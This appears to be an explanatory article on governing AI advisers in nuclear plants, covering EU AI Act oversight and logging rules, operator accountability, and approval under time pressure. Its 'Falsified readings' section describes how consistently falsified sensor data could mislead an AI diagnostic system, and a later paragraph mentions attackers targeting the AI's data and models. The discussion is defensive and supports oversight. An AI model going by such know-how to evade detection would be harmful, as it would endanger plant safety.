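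High-risk systems must record events automatically and allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing them must be able to understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. An operator can have a working stop button without knowing when to press it, and Bye asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight".

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these requirements to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so when a company must comply depends on that amendment.

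### Falsified readings

A safety case also has to consider falsified readings. If an attacker changes the leaking tank's inflow reading from 110 cubic metres an hour to 100, it matches the outflow, and the only remaining clue is the valve position of 88%. The readings are now identical to those for a drop in supply pressure, so a diagnostic program could reasonably diagnose that instead. If the attacker also changes the valve reading to 80%, the tank looks normal.

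If an attacker falsifies the readings consistently, more AI analysis of those readings cannot reveal the attack. The check needs information that the attacker doesn't control, such as a local gauge that a field operator reads, or a sensor wired only to the protection system. Real attackers may be less thorough and leave inconsistencies that software can find. A report published by the NRC examines whether machine learning can distinguish cyberattacks from normal operation and ordinary faults.

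Attackers could also target the AI system itself. ONR wants companies to trace where outside data, models and software come from, and to keep checking after installation. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries issued principles for AI in industrial control. The agencies call for human oversight and for systems that fail safely.

### Who answers for the decision

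The company that holds a British nuclear plant's licence remains legally accountable even if it hands some of the work to a supplier. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) foresees that suppliers may withhold details of their models or training data as trade secrets. The company would then be accountable for a system it could not fully examine.

This doesn't settle how the company treats an operator who followed bad advice or rejected good advice. NCC Group warns that companies often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", someone to take the blame for errors they had little chance of spotting. Hindsight makes this worse, because after an accident an operator can be blamed either for following the advice without checking it or for rejecting it.

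An operator who expects blame only for rejecting advice will tend to accept it, which makes the operator's approval less useful as a check. It is fairer to judge operators on whether their decision was reasonable given what they could see and the time they had. American nuclear rules allow a plant to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and a licensed senior operator approves. A company could follow this precedent by protecting operators who reject an AI system's advice in good faith.

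### Approval under time pressure

One argument for human approval is that operators know things the AI doesn't, such as that a crew is working on a pump. NCC Group expects people to approve all or key AI decisions in most nuclear uses, but notes that this may not suit systems that decide quickly. Supervision works only if the operator can recognise a problem and still bring the plant to a safe state.

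Suppose an AI adviser makes one recommendation a minute and each takes three minutes to check properly. The operator can check a third of them and must approve the rest on trust or let them wait. Checking that third takes all of the operator's attention. Requiring a click for every action would give the company a record showing that a human approved every action, even though most were unchecked.

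An operator's approval of AI advice should count as a safeguard in a safety case only if the company has measured how much wrong advice its operators catch when working at a realistic pace. If they catch half the errors, the company can claim a twofold reduction in risk. Where there is no time to check, as in the last seconds of the Spanish blackout, the protection has to be automatic.

### What to record

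The AI Act generally requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a plant. The feedwater valve that failed to reopen at Davis-Besse in June 1985 had stuck in the same way 15 months earlier, and investigators needed both events to see that the first repair had not worked.

Investigators would need a log of the AI's inputs, version and advice, the operator's response, when the advice appeared on the screen, and which other alarms needed attention at the time. Without the last two, they can't tell whether the operator had time to check the advice. If the AI filters alarms, the log should include the ones it hid.

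Engineers should review rejected advice as carefully as accepted advice. If operators rejected 50 recommendations in a year and engineers later found that 40 of those recommendations were wrong, the company would have evidence both that the AI makes mistakes and that operators catch some of them. But operators may be reluctant to record their honest reasons for rejecting advice if managers use the same records to judge their performance.
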